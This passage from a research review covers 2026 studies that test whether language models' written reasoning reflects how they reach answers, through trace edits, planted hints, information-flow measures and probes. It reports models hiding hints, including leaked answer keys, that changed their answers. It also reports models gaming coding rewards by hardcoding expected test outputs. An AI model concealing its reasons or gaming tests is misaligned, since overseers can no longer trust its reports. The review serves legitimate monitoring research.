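Patching can work in other setups. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied activations from single tokens of a trace into a run where the model had to answer GSM8K problems without showing its steps. For over 99% of problems, at least one such copy led to the right answer, including most problems where the original trace had ended in a wrong answer.

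That percentage is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tried every token at about half the layers, which gave each problem many chances to succeed. When they replaced the activations in successful copies with random ones of the same size, 21% still led to the right answer. Many of the successful copies also made the model write out its reasoning after all. The activations may have contained part of the solution or simply prompted the model to work step by step.

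#### Why did steering help in one study and not the other?

The two studies steered models in nearly opposite ways. Phan and colleagues added a vector associated with words such as "Wait", which encourages checking, whereas Yuan and colleagues removed a direction associated with wrong answers. If that direction contained something like awareness of an error, removing it would make the model less likely to check, much as negative steering did in Phan and colleagues' study. If it mostly reflected the problem's difficulty, removing it would not make the problem easier.

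The errors in the studies also differed. A model that can add 3 and 4 can correct a wrong sum if something prompts it to redo the addition. Qwen2.5-3B got about half of the MATH-500 problems wrong by itself, and checking helps little if the model lacks the right method. Phan and colleagues also found only small gains on unaltered MATH-500 problems, so the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

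The choice of steering layer also differed. Phan and colleagues used the layer where steering had the largest effect on training problems, while Yuan and colleagues used the one where the probe was most accurate. A property may be easy to detect at a layer where changing it has little effect.

### Doubt helps if someone else supplies it

A wrong intermediate result stays in the text, so a model with low confidence in it could go back and fix it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four open models to rate their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each trace.

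At that step, each model's average confidence that everything so far was right was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of errors for Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% for the other models. Among steps at the same position in a trace, confidence distinguished right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

Theron then replaced the confidence ratings at the error with either 95% or 10% and let each model continue. All four models gave more correct answers with the 10% rating.

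| Model | Right after a 95% rating | Right after a 10% rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% |

These models could therefore act on doubt but seldom expressed it when it was needed. When Theron put a 10% rating after a correct step, the misplaced doubt lowered Llama's success rate from 81.8% to 68.8%.

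Whether adding doubt pays off depends on how often it falls on a real error. If p is that share, doubt improves accuracy when

p × gain on errors > (1 − p) × loss on correct steps

For Llama, the gain is 10.2 points and the loss is 13.0, so at least 56% of the flagged steps must be wrong for the gain to offset the loss. When models were told to re-examine earlier steps after a low rating, the required share ranged from about 21% for Phi-4 to 81% for Mistral.

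A model's probabilities can change even if it expresses no doubt. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", as the model wrote it. Entropy rose over the next few tokens in all 19 open models, but the share of answers that remarked on the odd word ranged from 1% to 46%. Higher entropy after such a swap need not mean that the model detected tampering. The replaced words also weren't part of a calculation, so this result is only loosely comparable to the arithmetic networks' response to a contradiction.

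### Errors in reasoning from documents

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collects naturally occurring errors from ten models answering questions about supplied texts. Human annotators checked each step of 437 traces. Pham and colleagues use "unfaithful" in its other sense, for steps that the text doesn't support. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer.

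When a model gives the right answer after an unsupported step, the step may be irrelevant to the conclusion, or it may be true but based on outside knowledge, which also counts as unsupported here. The model may also be right by luck, since some of the questions are multiple-choice. Pham and colleagues did not alter any steps to find out which of these happened.

The researchers chose traces on which three language-model judges disagreed, and these probably contain subtler errors than most. The 49.5% figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary use either.

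### Wrong results from tools

When a model works as an agent, many of its intermediate results come from software tools, and it often can't recalculate them from the prompt. The direct route from prompt to answer may therefore not exist. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on online shopping tasks. In one illustration, a customer mostly watches local football videos, but a tool gives the customer's main interest as "blockchain".

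The researchers selected 167 points in recorded tasks and made three versions of each, in which the tool result was right, wrong without any warning, or visibly missing or failed. The agent continued from there and could call the tool again.

| Model | Success with the right result | With a silent error | With a visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 36% | 53% |

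Across all ten models, silent errors cut success roughly in half. The agents noticed 21% to 34% of these errors, counting an error as noticed only if the agent both pointed out a problem and acted on it. But failure to notice explains only part of the loss. Claude's success rate fell by 26 points even when the failure was obvious, and by another 10 points when it was silent.

Noticing an error also did not ensure recovery. Agents that noticed one succeeded 66% of the time if they called the tool again and 39% of the time if they did not. Some that called it again obtained the right value but later replaced it with an assumption. When Zhang and colleagues told three models to question every tool result before using it, the models noticed more errors, but their success rates rose only modestly, and Claude's did not rise.

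#### Other evidence from frontier models

Planted-error experiments on the leading closed models are difficult because their developers don't let outsiders write part of the model's thinking. For this reason, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* Even when warned that their thinking might have been edited, these models usually detected the edits only slightly better than chance. In most tests on two of the three benchmarks, they did not reliably notice that the second half of their thinking was missing. Napa and colleagues suspect that closed frontier models would do better.

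Less direct tests of closed models also found silent repairs. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers removed essential parts of technical definitions and asked models whether the definitions were correct. GPT-5.2 restored the missing part of one definition in its reasoning but still accepted the incomplete version, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with another. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 often did not follow a preference researchers inserted into its output, yet failed to identify the text as someone else's. That experiment tested preferences, so it doesn't show how the model would treat a wrong sum.

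Frontier models also have trouble finding errors when asked to look for them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gave them records of failed agent runs and asked where each had gone wrong. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.8% and 45.8%.

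## How can one test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning?

Replacing the 18 in `2×9−19 → 18−19 →` gives a result that is easy to interpret, because we know exactly which answer would come from the new number and which from the original expression. Traces in ordinary language are harder to test this way because they often repeat facts from the prompt and state the answer before the model gives it. Researchers therefore also plant hints in prompts, measure how information reaches the answer, and look for the point at which the model's answer is fixed.

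### Editing the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that later studies still use.

| Edit | Procedure | Result if the answer depends on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the trace after some sentence and ask for the answer immediately | The answer often changes |
| Inserted mistake | Replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model write the rest | The answer changes, unless the model corrects the mistake |
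| Paraphrase | Have another model reword the beginning, then let the first model write the rest | Accuracy stays the same |
| Filler | Replace the whole trace with dots | Accuracy falls to its level without a trace |

Jia and Mu point out that cutting a trace short shows whether the model needs it, while inserting a mistake shows whether a wrong trace constrains what the model does next. The other two edits test for hidden uses of a trace. If rewording it lowered accuracy, the model might be storing information in its choice of words. If replacing it with dots raised accuracy, the model might be using the extra tokens for computation that the text doesn't show.

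Lanham and colleagues applied the edits to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences. To score the truncation and mistake edits, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the edit and measured the area above the curve. The score is 0 if the answer never changes. The table shows four of the eight sets.

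| Questions | Accuracy without → with a trace | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The LogiQA row shows that a trace can change answers without improving overall accuracy. The trace turned some wrong answers into right ones and about as many right answers into wrong ones.

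The ARC Easy row is hard to interpret because the model is so accurate without its trace. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without the trace, it must be right both times on at least 92% of the questions, so its answer can change on at most 8% of them, even if it relies entirely on the trace whenever it has one. A truncation test can't distinguish a model that ignores its steps from one that uses them but could answer as well without them.

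The same problem affects the study's best-known result, that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. In a separate test on sums, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. Both findings would follow if larger models got more questions right without a trace. That lower need for a trace doesn't establish that larger models make less use of the traces they write.

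Filler did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals. This is evidence against hidden computation and coded wording in that model. These findings do not apply to every network, since the maze networks benefited from training on irrelevant traces.

#### How researchers edit traces now

Recent studies differ in how they edit the reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) cuts one third of the trace instead of trying every sentence, so its truncation scores are not comparable with the areas in the table above. It also replaces each character with dots for the filler test and uses a small helper model to write the mistakes and paraphrases. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) alters steps at up to five positions in a trace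 and removes everything after the altered step, to find the position where an error most influences the answer.

A stricter version checks what the answer changes to. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses tasks that a program can solve. The researchers change one intermediate value, and the model passes only if it gives the answer that the program computes from the changed value. They also make a placebo edit that preserves the meaning, after which the answer should stay the same. This avoids counting a model as faithful when any edit would have changed its answer.

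Passing an edit test is not a good training goal in itself. *CRoS* (2026) reports that two truncation-based rewards for passing such tests shortened traces to averages of 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when the reward depended only on the final answer. The share of informative steps fell from 52% to 41% and 31%. A reward for changing the answer after an inserted mistake reduced the share of traces containing self-correction from 18% to 12%. This makes sense because a model that corrects the mistake keeps its original answer and so fails the test.

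### When the answer is only a copy

Even when altering the trace changes the answer, the model may not have relied on the reasoning steps. Many traces end by stating the result, and a model may just copy that number into its final answer. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested this on GSM8K word problems with three small models (between 1 and 2 billion weights) from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For problems that each model had solved, Liu altered the model's trace, added the marker that normally comes before the final answer, and let the model fill in the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

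| What the model received | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original trace | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Intermediate numbers wrong, stated result right | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Intermediate numbers right, stated result wrong | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Trace cut off before the result first appears | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No trace | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Once the trace contained the result, the intermediate numbers hardly mattered. (Gemma's scores are lower throughout because it handled the test's format badly.) The last three rows are more surprising, because Qwen solved 40% of the problems from the intermediate steps alone, but only 8% when a wrong result followed the same steps. In about three quarters of the cases that the models solved from a cut-off trace, only one operation remained. The models could do this arithmetic, but when the trace ended in a wrong result, they copied it instead.

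Liu also left the right result in place and added a wrong number after it. Qwen and Llama answered with the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. Gemma did so only 12% to 19% of the time, on a subset of problems where the format worked.

The wording around the number made a large difference:

| Text added at the end | Qwen copies the number | Llama copies the number |
|---|---|---|
| "the answer is" and the number | 89% | 88% |
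| A remark that it "should be" the number | 77% | 85% |
| The number alone | 45% | 26% |
| "Note:" and the number | 21% | 34% |

The models therefore mostly copy a number that the text presents as the answer, rather than just any number in the last position. This may not always be a fault. If a solution ends by stating that the answer should really be 50, giving 50 is one way of following the text. It is a poor response because the earlier steps show that the statement is wrong, and these models rarely take that into account.

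Larger models copy much less. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters copied the wrong number 9.5% of the time, and a Llama model with 8 billion did so 4.5% to 32% of the time, depending on the number. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a similar trend by giving models correct solutions with a wrong last line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

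#### What copying does to an edit test

A model that copies the last number in its trace as its answer may still have used the written steps to work out that number. When Liu's models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in the trace 96% to 97% of the time, as we would expect if they calculated the result and then reported it. Liu makes no claim about how the models produced the trace.

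An edit test can mislead us if the model simply copies its answer from the last line of its reasoning. If we change an early step but not the last line, the model will repeat the old result and seem to ignore its reasoning. If we change the last line, the answer will change to match and the model will seem faithful, although it didn't need to reason to copy the answer.

When Garcia corrupted the last third of GSM8K solutions, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points. It fell by only 4 points when Garcia first removed just the line that states the answer. Someone who had run only the first test would have concluded that most of the important reasoning happens near the end.

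Garcia recommends three controls: asking the question without any trace, checking where the trace states its answer, and editing every part of the trace instead of one. The first is needed because a model that can answer without the trace will give the same answer after most edits. Researchers can also delete everything after the edited step and have the model write the rest again, as Jia and Mu did with their planted errors, so that no old result is left to copy.

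#### The edits applied to 2×9−19

The arithmetic chain doesn't have this problem because its answer doesn't appear earlier in the text, so a network that answers 21 after 40−19 must have subtracted. The next table shows how the four edits would work on this chain.

| Edit | Text before the answer | Stepwise network | Skip-step network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2×9−19 → 18−19 → | 96 | 96 |
| Truncation | 2×9−19 → | no basis for an answer | 96 |
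| Inserted mistake | 2×9−19 → 40−19 → | 21 | 96 |
| Paraphrase | 2×9−19 → 18+78 → | 96 | 96 |
| Filler | 2×9−19 → → → → → | no basis for an answer | 96 |

Truncation would not be informative in practice, although the table suggests it would. Every network in the experiment has learned to write the step after the first arrow, so it would output 18 there whichever route it uses to reach the answer. The filler chain is also unlike anything in the training data, so a skip-step network might fail on it for that reason alone.

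The paraphrase works because adding 78 is the same as subtracting 19 modulo 97. It doesn't distinguish the two networks, but it is a good control. Inserting a mistake is the only edit that both keeps the familiar format and separates the routes. Wang and colleagues used this edit for INR and IDS.

### Planting a hint

Unlike edit tests, which check whether the written steps affect the answer, a hint test checks whether the trace mentions something known to affect the answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they read the trace to see whether it acknowledges the hint. A complete trace would always acknowledge it.

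In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates are not a guide to current models.

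Young repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models, from 7 to 685 billion weights, on 498 questions about academic subjects. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to it in 10,276 cases, not counting one type of hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace relied openly on the hint. Young's second method accepted any trace containing certain keywords and passed the rest to a panel of three other models.

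| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged (Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
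| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints according to Sonnet 4 and 82.6% according to the other method. Young concludes that models are least open about hints that involve social pressure, such as the professor's opinion, and more open about hints that involve breaking rules. He also writes that the two methods rank the results similarly.

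The table doesn't support that. By the second method, which uses keywords, models acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. The models' ranking also changes. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of the 12 by Sonnet 4's judgments, at 68.3%, but first by keywords, at 98.9%. A likely reason is that a trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. The keyword method counts this as an acknowledgment, whereas Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint.

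Still, models differ widely by either method. With Sonnet 4, the rates range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and these two models are also near the ends of the other method's ranking. Model size explained very little of the variation.

In Young's hint test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young used more explicit hints and a different judge, and the company serving the model may have updated it. A rate from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without the exact wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

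#### Some switches may be accidents

A model may give a different answer when asked the same question again, even without a hint, and sometimes the new answer will happen to be the hinted one. In that case the hint did not influence the answer, but the test still counts the trace as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

Young asked each question only once without a hint, so we don't know how often answers switched by accident. If accidental switches occurred in 2% of all runs, there would be about 120 among the 5,976 runs for each hint. That is under 4% of the switches after the leaked answer key but 18% of those after the reminder of an earlier answer, so accidental switches could explain some of the reminder's low score. Asking every question a second time without a hint would show how much.

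#### What silence shows

If a hint changed the answer, a trace that doesn't mention it omits a cause, which is a serious gap for anyone relying on the trace to learn why the model chose an option. But as Zaman and Srivastava argue, an unmentioned hint can still act through the written steps, for instance by leading the model to look for arguments in favor of option C.

One could test this by taking the trace the model wrote with the hint, cutting it off before it states an answer so the model can't simply copy it, and placing it after the original question without the hint. If the model still answers C, the trace was enough to reproduce the hint's effect. If it goes back to its first answer, the hint must have affected the answer partly through something other than the trace.

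Leaving a hint out of the final response also isn't evidence that a model intended to hide it. Young found that keywords for the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final responses, and describes this as systematic suppression. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hints in 93% of its thinking and in none of its responses. But the prompt asked for one option, and a reply that gives only the option leaves out all of the reasoning, not just the hint.

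A model that acknowledges a planted hint could still leave other, untested influences out of its trace. Whether it acknowledges an influence also seems to depend on the kind of influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Measuring the flow of information

A hint test needs a new hint for every influence one wants to study. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that work on any prompt P, trace C and answer A. They require three things of a faithful trace:

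- **Sufficiency.** The trace determines the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness.** Once we know the trace, the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the mutual information.
- **Necessity.** Changing the trace changes the answer.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* uses the same kind of conditional mutual information to measure how much each step depends on the steps before it.

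Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the trace to a separate reference model and calculating the entropy of its answer. They use a separate model to test whether an outside reader could find the information in the text.

For the other two properties, they block parts of the network's attention. Let p(A | P, C) be its normal distribution over answers. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt gives p(A | C), and blocking attention from the answer to the trace gives p(A | P). They then calculate two KL divergences:

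direct effect = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

A faithful trace should have a low direct effect and a high necessity.

#### The measures on the arithmetic chain

For 2×9−19 → 18−19 → 96, the step is sufficient whatever the network does, because anyone who knows the rules can get 96 from 18−19. The other two measures depend on the network. If the network is normally certain of 96 but outputs a uniform distribution when it loses all the information it uses, the divergence is ln 97, or 4.57 nats.

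| Network | Direct effect (prompt blocked) | Necessity (step blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 0 | 4.57 |
| Skip-step | 4.57 | 0 |
| Can answer from either one | 0 | 0 |
| Needs both | 4.57 | 4.57 |

Unlike an edit, this test doesn't require a contradiction, and the two measures together distinguish all four cases. In the third row, a network with a spare route has a direct effect of zero, as a stepwise network does, so only the necessity score shows that it doesn't need the step.

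However, blocking attention removes less information than the notation suggests. The network computed its activations at 18−19 while it could still attend to the prompt, so they may already contain the result of 2×9−19, which the answer position can then read. A skip-step network that stored its result this way would look stepwise. Replacing the 18 with 40 would reveal the skipped step if the stored result still came from the prompt, because the network would still answer 96.

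#### Gradients

Jia and colleagues prefer a different pair of measures, based on slopes. For each token t, they calculate how strongly a small change in its embedding e (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network) would affect the loss L on the answer:

g(t) = ‖ ∂L / ∂e(t) ‖

The direct effect is the prompt's share of the total over all tokens, and necessity is the reasoning trace's share. Computing both takes one backward pass and does not require blocking attention.

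Shares depend on length, though. The prompt 2×9−19 has five tokens and the step 18−19 has three. If the answer were equally sensitive to all eight, the prompt's share would be 63% and the step's 38%, leaving aside the arrows and the answer itself. With a 100-token prompt and a 900-token trace, equal sensitivity would give the trace 90%. A model whose traces get longer during training could therefore score higher on necessity without relying more on any one step. Slopes also describe only the effects of tiny changes, so they may not predict the effect of replacing 18 with 40.

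#### Do the measures agree with anything else?

To validate the measures, the researchers tested two models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four frontier models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity measure based on KL divergence rated it as less faithful.

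The hints may explain the reversal. A hinted prompt already names an option, so a model may choose that option even without access to its trace. The distribution over answers then barely changes, even if the model normally relies on its trace. Jia and colleagues attribute the result to a bias in the measure, which they don't trust by itself. They also found that the KL measure of direct effect is erratic when the model is almost certain of its answer.

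The other measures' agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. There are only two models to rank, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

#### Training a model to route answers through its trace

Jia and colleagues also applied the idea to training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward for the right answer strengthens whatever produced it, including a shortcut from the prompt. They kept the rewards and changed only how the weights are updated. The most successful version, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the update. Two others block the connections from the answer to the prompt, one completely and the other only for learning. The last, FACT, disturbs the network's representation of the prompt during the update to make shortcuts from the prompt less reliable.

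They tried these methods on three tasks.

In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and rarely mentioned them in its written reasoning. All four methods made it mention the guess more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

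The rate of mentions is a loose measure here, since it counts any trace that contains the guessed number. When the guess is right, a trace that works out the answer properly contains that number too. A second test is more convincing. The researchers changed the guess either in the prompt or in the trace and compared the resulting shifts in the answer:

(shift from trace − shift from prompt) / (shift from trace + shift from prompt)

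If changing the trace moves the distribution by 3 nats and changing the prompt moves it by 1, the score is 0.5. Ordinary training pushed the score further and further below zero. It stayed near zero or above with CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods.

In the second task, models with 4 and 12 billion weights had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. With every training method, the 4-billion-weight model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its traces almost never mentioned the table. Three of the four other methods made the table appear in the traces much more often, the exception being blocking the connections for learning only.

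The third task tested whether the effect carries over to new situations. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints afterward. CoT Gradient did not make the model less likely to follow the hints, but about 90% of the traces that led to a hinted answer contained some sign of the hint. With ordinary training, this share fell during training. Both methods produced the same accuracy on problems without hints.

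The methods therefore made shortcuts easier to see more reliably than they prevented them, which is still useful for monitoring the model. But the evidence from the code example is limited. The trace there contains the table almost exactly as it appears in the final program, so the model may write the table in the trace and copy it into its answer, and the trace need not explain what led it to cheat.

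### Finding out when the answer is fixed

If a model has already settled on its answer before it writes the first step, the steps can't be how it got there. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for that moment in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion weights. A typical problem is

A=2+B, B=3+4, A=?

and the model writes

A=2+B, B=3+4, B=7, A=2+B, A=2+7, A=9

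All values are single digits. The final 9 doesn't appear earlier in the text, so the model can't copy it.

For every token position and layer, the researchers trained a probe on 10,000 problems to read the value of A or B from the activations. They tested each probe on 2,000 other problems with different sums, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing the training sums. They took the first position where a probe reached 90% accuracy as the point when the model has the value.

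For Qwen2.5-7B, no probe predicted the value of A with more than 18% accuracy before the trace began. The figure was almost the same for several other models, which suggests that the probes were only predicting the most common digit. The probes could read A only at the last equation of the trace, and could read B at the equation B=7, just before the model wrote the 7.

B is less clear than A. Probes could recover B about half the time while the model was still reading the problem, and two thirds of the time in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 90% threshold hides this partial early calculation. Before writing anything, the models seem to start on sums that take one operation, but not on those that take two.

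#### Does the model use the value it wrote?

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the answer depends on the values that the probes detected. They copied activations from a run on a problem with a different answer, one equation and four layers at a time, and left the text of the trace unchanged.

Copying activations from the trace often changed the final answer, while copying them from the problem statement had little effect, as we would expect of a stepwise model. The 7 in A=2+7 changed when the researchers patched the equation B=7, but not when they patched B=3+4. The model apparently reads the written 7 instead of adding 3 and 4 again.

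The most telling result, reported in an appendix, is that Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of these problems when the examples in the prompt showed answers without any steps. So it can often find the answer directly, yet it relies on its steps when it writes them. The small arithmetic networks trained on error-free data behaved the same way. Truncation tests, which measure whether a model can answer without a trace, are therefore weak evidence of what it does when it has one.

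The model also appears to do more of the computation in advance when it will have to answer sooner. When the examples showed immediate answers, the best probe for A reached 41% before the model wrote anything, compared with 18% when the model was about to write a full trace.

#### Questions with an early answer

These problems all require calculation. Kudo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cox (2025) in which a probe could predict the final answer to sports questions before the trace began, but did poorly on a logic task. Recalling a known fact doesn't require intermediate steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that a model may continue to write reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. Garcia, however, found that models settled fewer than 5% of final answers early while writing out their solutions.

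A model might have a first guess before it starts reasoning and still revise it if the steps lead elsewhere. Someone relying on a probe that finds this guess would classify the trace as a rationalization, even though the steps could still have changed the outcome. Testing whether they could would require inserting a mistake after the point where the probe first succeeds, letting the model continue, and checking whether the answer changes.

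## Do the tests agree, and what can mislead them?

Researchers can score the same trace for faithfulness using edits, hints, attention measures or probes. In 2026, several groups compared such scores with human labels and with each other, and found little agreement. If the scores all measured one property, they would rise and fall together.

### Scores against human labels

FaithCoT-Bench is a collection of 1,364 traces in which four language models answer questions about algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine. Experts labeled 1,304 of the traces as faithful or unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested how well various scores predict these labels, which turned out to depend heavily on whether the answer was right:

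| | Labeled faithful | Labeled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |

The experts called 45% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. A rule that calls a trace unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.70. The rule requires an answer key, but it serves as a baseline, and none of the algorithmic scores matched it. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.78 when the researchers asked it to rate each trace without showing it the right answer.

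To see what the scores add, Angdembay and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for wrong and right answers:

| Score | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Number of steps | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Steps that don't follow from earlier text | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Among the wrong answers, only the judge clearly beat chance. Among the right answers, counting unsupported steps worked, but mostly because longer traces have more steps of every kind; the share of steps that were unsupported predicted nothing.

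Step removal is a relative of the truncation test. It deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability:

score = average over steps of | p(answer | whole trace) − p(answer | trace without that step) |

A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful trace, but an AUROC of 0.33 means that a trace labeled faithful scores below one labeled unfaithful about two times out of three. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can really solve the problem can also fill in a missing step, so its answer barely changes. The score would then measure whether the model needs the trace rather than whether it uses it. Traces with right answers and faithful labels averaged 0.23, while the other three groups averaged 0.37 to 0.41.

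The experts' labels could also be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people who read an explanation can judge only how plausible it is. The experts saw the text and probably knew whether the answer was right, but they couldn't see the computation. A score that measures whether the answer changes is closer to the causal meaning of faithfulness than an expert's opinion, even if it is a poor measure. The comparison shows that neither can replace the other, but not which is more accurate.

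The labels are also somewhat unstable. In the version described in the benchmark's paper, 52% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers, compared with 69% in the release that Angdembay and colleagues used. Until July 2026, the documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two columns of results.

#### Labels from hints

The researchers also built a test set without annotators. They took problems a model had got wrong, added a hint toward the right answer, and kept the traces that reached it without mentioning the hint. These traces again scored as more faithful under step removal than the model's unaided solutions, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Qwen-2.5-7B. However, the unaided solutions all come from problems the model can solve, where a missing step should matter least. The researchers acknowledge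 that the result mainly confirms their explanation.

Llama solved 59% of the same questions when asked them again without a hint, so many of the switches could have happened without the hint. This control seems to matter a great deal, at least for problems near the limit of a model's ability, and Young's hint experiment lacked it.

#### What probes add

Angdembay and colleagues then trained probes to predict the human labels from activations at the end of each trace. A probe for Llama's wrong answers, where the algorithmic scores had failed, reached 0.67 on traces it had not seen. They found no reliable signal for Qwen's wrong answers, but a probe for its right answers reached 0.70. Probes trained on wrong answers did not work on right ones, and vice versa. The experts may have been labeling two different things in the two cases, but with 126 to 200 traces in each group, the samples may be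 too small to tell.

On Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores had almost no correlation (0.05) with those of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the two scores together predicted the labels slightly better than the judge's alone. The activations therefore seem to contain information that this judge's scores don't capture, though this result comes from only 144 traces.

A probe's training data also matter. The researchers gave seven models the right answer and told them to justify it. In all seven, probes could distinguish the resulting traces from genuine solutions, but the probes they tested on the human-labeled traces did not recognize the unfaithful ones. Probes trained on the hinted traces did somewhat better, averaging 0.62 across layers for Llama's wrong answers. A probe's success on its own training task is therefore weak evidence of what it detects. Yuan and colleagues' error probe, for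 example, seemed to respond largely to difficulty.

### An intervention test beside older measures

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, proposed a measure that changes activations instead of text. They have a model answer each question twice, once directly and once after a trace, and keep the questions on which the two answers agree. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, shows which features are active at the answer position in both runs. The researchers remove these shared features from the direct run and measure how far the answer's probability falls:

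Δp = p(answer) − p(answer without the shared features)

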